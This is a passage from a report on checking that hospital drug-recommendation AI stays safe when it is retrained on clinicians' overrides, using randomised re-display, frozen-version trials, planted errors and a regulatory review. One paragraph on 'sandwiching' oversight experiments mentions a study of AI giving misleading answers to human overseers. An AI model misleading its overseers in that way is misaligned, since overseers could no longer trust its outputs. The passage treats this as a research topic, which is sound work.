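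These methods adjust only for what is in the records. If the records didn't show who was severely ill, every patient would get the same weight and the difference would stay at 23 points. This is a serious limitation in practice, because the overrides engineers most want to learn from are those based on something missing from the records.

Comparing outcomes before and after a release avoids the problem of who overrode what, but other changes over the same period can also affect outcomes. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* describes a before-and-after study, covering more than 51,000 adults, of an AI that screens hospital patients in Wisconsin for opioid problems. With AI screening, the odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.30 to 0.91). But readmission was a secondary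 outcome, and the study did not fully control for trends unrelated to the AI. The AI also did about as well as doctors alone at starting specialist consultations, so it isn't obvious how it would have prevented so many readmissions.

### Harm that nobody records

Outcome checks also miss outcomes that the records leave out. Singh and colleagues point out that patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and that records capture deaths and hospital stays much better than symptoms or gradual decline.

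Suppose an update causes a slow loss of kidney function in 50 of 1,000 patients. If only a fifth of patients have another kidney test in time, the records will show about 10 cases. The same update might spare 20 patients a hospital stay, and nearly all of those would be recorded. The hospital would then see about 20 patients helped and 10 harmed, when the true figures were 20 and 50.

The hospital can reduce this error by paying for the missing tests in a random sample. Testing 200 patients would give an estimate of about 5% with kidney damage, give or take three percentage points. The hospital should also report how often it knows the outcome for each group of patients, since a group that rarely comes back will otherwise look healthy.

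Payment rules can also help. Singh and colleagues favour contracts like the US government's ACCESS model, which requires measuring each patient at the start and again later, and pays if the patient has reached a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within the year. This records an outcome for every patient, but only for the conditions the contract covers.

### Showing dropped recommendations again

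Randomisation solves the problem of information missing from the records. It can also bring back recommendations that have disappeared. If a system has stopped recommending the heart failure drug, software can show the recommendation again for a few suitable patients chosen at random, and doctors can still reject it.

Engineers then compare everyone in the "shown" group with everyone in the "not shown" group, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Because chance decided who was in which group, the two should be alike even in ways that nobody recorded. Doctors reject some of the recommendations and start the drug on their own in other patients, so engineers divide by the difference in how many patients got it:

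$$\text{effect of the drug} = \frac{\text{outcome rate if shown} - \text{outcome rate if not shown}}{\text{share on the drug if shown} - \text{share on the drug if not shown}}$$

If hospital stays fall from 20% to 18.5% and use of the drug rises from 5% to 35%, the drug's estimated effect is −1.5/0.30, a drop of five percentage points in hospital stays. This estimate applies to patients who got the drug because of the recommendation, and it assumes that showing the recommendation affected them in no other way.

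The method needs a lot of patients. A system that showed the recommendation to one suitable patient in 20 would need about 111,000 suitable patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Showing it to half would reduce the number needed to about 22,000, but few hospitals could reach even that many alone.

Counting how many clinicians accept the recommendation when they see it again would be much quicker, but the 35 who had never started the drug would mostly reject it again. The hospital could learn from their responses only if it also offered them the support described earlier.

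Singh and colleagues also recommend tracking which recommendations the system has stopped making and comparing them with guidelines. This takes few resources and works at any hospital. If a recommendation appeared 400 times last spring and three times this spring, someone should find out why. The list omits any recommendation the system should have made but never did.

### Trials against a frozen version

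A hospital can compare an updated system with a frozen earlier version, which gets current patient data but keeps its old rules and weights. Freezing the earlier version matters because each month's system might look about as good as the last, even when small updates have added up to a large change over a year.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency recommended something similar in guidance on banks' statistical models (reproduced in FDIC, 2024). They advised banks to run the original and adjusted models side by side, compare both with actual outcomes, and expect to make further changes if the adjusted model did no better. This works well for forecasts, since both models can predict the same event. But when two versions recommend different drugs, the patient gets only one of them, so a fair comparison usually needs randomisation.

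A trial can be much smaller if the hospital runs both versions on every patient and has software choose at random between them only where they disagree. Suppose an update changes the recommendation for 3% of patients and halves the rate of harm among them, from 20% to 10%. Across all patients, harm falls only from about 5% to 4.7%, and an ordinary trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Randomizing only where the versions disagree reduces this to about 200 patients per group. The hospital would have to run both versions on roughly 13,000 patients to find those 400.

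The smaller trial misses any effect on the other 97%. An update with a more confident tone might lead pharmacists to check less carefully even when both versions recommend the same drug. The hospital has to randomise whole wards to detect that, as the intensive care trial of drug interaction alerts randomised whole units.

Neither kind of trial can keep up with a company like Cursor, which can release several versions a day. A hospital could run quick tests on each update and hold a trial only once or twice a year, comparing the frozen version with one that includes all the recent updates. Such a trial would not reveal a fault that both versions share, such as relying on last year's kidney results.

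### Experts who know more than the operators

An expert review takes days instead of months. The 2011 bank guidance says that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for building or using it, and should have no stake in the result. They also need enough authority to get the model changed. For the hospital, that suggests using specialists from elsewhere who have never worked with the system. They should judge each case before seeing the system's answer, and should not know which version produced it.

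Researchers use the term *sandwiching* for tests in which experts check what less expert people taught a system whose ability lies between that of the two groups. The less expert group oversees the system and tries to get good work out of it without the experts' help. The experts then judge how well the group did, or the researchers use an answer key instead. Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People with no special knowledge answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and did better than they or the chatbot did alone. Wen and colleagues' test of misleading answers, described earlier, had a similar structure.

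A hospital could train its system on ward pharmacists' overrides and test it against kidney specialists, whose opinions are not used in training. If the system starts to agree more with the pharmacists and less with the specialists, it is probably learning the pharmacists' mistakes. If it ends up agreeing with the specialists more than the pharmacists do, the training has made it better than a copy of the pharmacists.

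Specialists are expensive, and they work from the same incomplete records as the system. They may also have learned the same outdated rule as the pharmacists. The hospital should report how often specialists disagree with each other, because leaving those cases out makes the test easier than the actual work. Once a system is better than the specialists at a task, as the ear disease AI was with still images, their disagreement with it no longer shows which is wrong.

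### Planted errors and accepted outputs

The rejection rate may fall because the system has changed or because the pharmacists have. Planted cases can distinguish between these causes. The hospital mixes invented patients into the pharmacists' normal work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one, and records which recommendations the pharmacists reject. Airports similarly add images of weapons to luggage scans.

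In the notation used earlier, the planted cases give estimates of *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that pharmacists reject, and *f*, the share of right ones. Together with the ordinary rejection rate *R*, these give the share of real recommendations that are right:

$$a = \frac{d - R}{d - f}$$

Suppose pharmacists reject 60% of wrong recommendations (*d*), 10% of right ones (*f*) and 20% of all recommendations. Then 80% of the recommendations are right. After an update, the overall rejection rate falls to 14%, while *f* stays at 10%. If pharmacists still catch 60% of errors, accuracy has risen to 92%. If the planted cases show that they now catch only 30%, accuracy is still 80%, and the update has only made errors harder to notice.

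The estimate is rough unless the hospital plants many cases. If pharmacists catch 30% of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%, which puts accuracy between 64% and 86% even if the other two figures are exact. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. If engineers invent obvious mistakes, pharmacists will catch more of them than they do in practice, and the system will look better than it is. Reusing errors the system has really made is safer. The software must also block any order for an invented patient, and the pharmacists should know that such cases exist.

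Specialists can audit the recommendations that pharmacists accepted by reading a random sample and counting the errors, which doesn't require inventing anything. In the example, 8 of every 80 accepted recommendations were wrong before the update (10%). If the pharmacists then catch only half as many errors, 14 of every 86 are wrong (16%), even though the rejection rate has improved. A review of only rejected recommendations would miss all of these errors.

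Confirming a low error rate takes a long time. If specialists review 300 accepted recommendations and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At five minutes each, checking them takes 25 hours. An audit also can't find an error if the chart itself is wrong or out of date.

### What the rules require

In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to review a plan for future changes to an AI medical device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The company then doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan. The final guidance, from August 2025, also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance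 on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.

A company could write such a plan for regular retraining on overrides, but its choice of validation method would matter a great deal. If the plan tested each update only against the judgments of the clinicians who had supplied the overrides, it would repeat the circular test every time.

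Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment delaying the high-risk rules came into force on July 27, 2026, days before they were due to apply. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The later date would probably apply to drug recommendation software that counts as a medical device.

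The Act also provides for monitoring after release. According to the text in the AI Act Explorer, this is partly because some systems keep learning, and providers should report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead to death or serious damage to health. That should help with sudden failures, but less with a recommendation that gradually disappears.

Advice on overrides for American banks has become vaguer. The 2011 guidance said banks should evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a likely sign that the model needed work. Regulators replaced it in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't mention overrides. The new guidance still recommends comparing models with real outcomes, partly to evaluate expert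 judgment, and in general terms it encourages feedback from users. Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for not following it.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the change also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that regulators promised to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of these systems.

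Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision support that learns from data. The review found no suggestion in any of them to involve health professionals in monitoring a system after its release, which is when override comments arrive.

### From the pharmacist's comment to an update

When the pharmacist rejects the drug and types "kidney function too low", the hospital should first save enough information to reconstruct the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system's version, the relevant input and output, and any safety-relevant departure from the advice. For this override, the record should include the kidney result the system used, the date of that result, and what the pharmacist ordered instead.

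Someone then compares the comment with the chart. In the earlier version of the case, the patient's kidney function is 24, the system's rule allows the drug down to 15, and the prescribing guidance sets the limit at 30. A kidney specialist from another hospital gets the same chart without the comment or the recommendation and chooses a dose. If the specialist would also withhold the drug, the guidance and the specialist's decision both give the hospital reason to change the rule without relying on the pharmacist. If the system had already adjusted the dose for weak kidneys, the hospital keeps the rule and might display the adjustment more clearly.

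Engineers raise the limit to 30 in a test copy and run both versions on last year's patients. If the recommendation changes for, say, 140 of 20,000 patients, all 140 should have had kidney function between 15 and 30. If any of them had healthy kidneys, the edit has gone wrong. The engineers also run saved cases with known answers, including patients who should still get the drug.

A randomised trial would make no sense for this edit, because half the patients would get a drug that the guidance says they shouldn't have. A trial would be more appropriate if the hospital had retrained a model on this comment and several hundred others, since nobody could then list everything that had changed. The trial would compare the new model with a frozen version in cases where the two disagreed, and leave out any recommendation that was clearly unsafe.

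Before the release, the hospital decides what would make it withdraw the change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that every update have validation criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the earlier version. The new rule might start on two wards. For the next few months, staff look up what patients with weak kidneys received instead of the drug and how they fared. They also pay for kidney tests in a sample of patients who haven't had one, read some of the recommendations pharmacists accepted, and check that patients with healthy kidneys get the drug as often as before.
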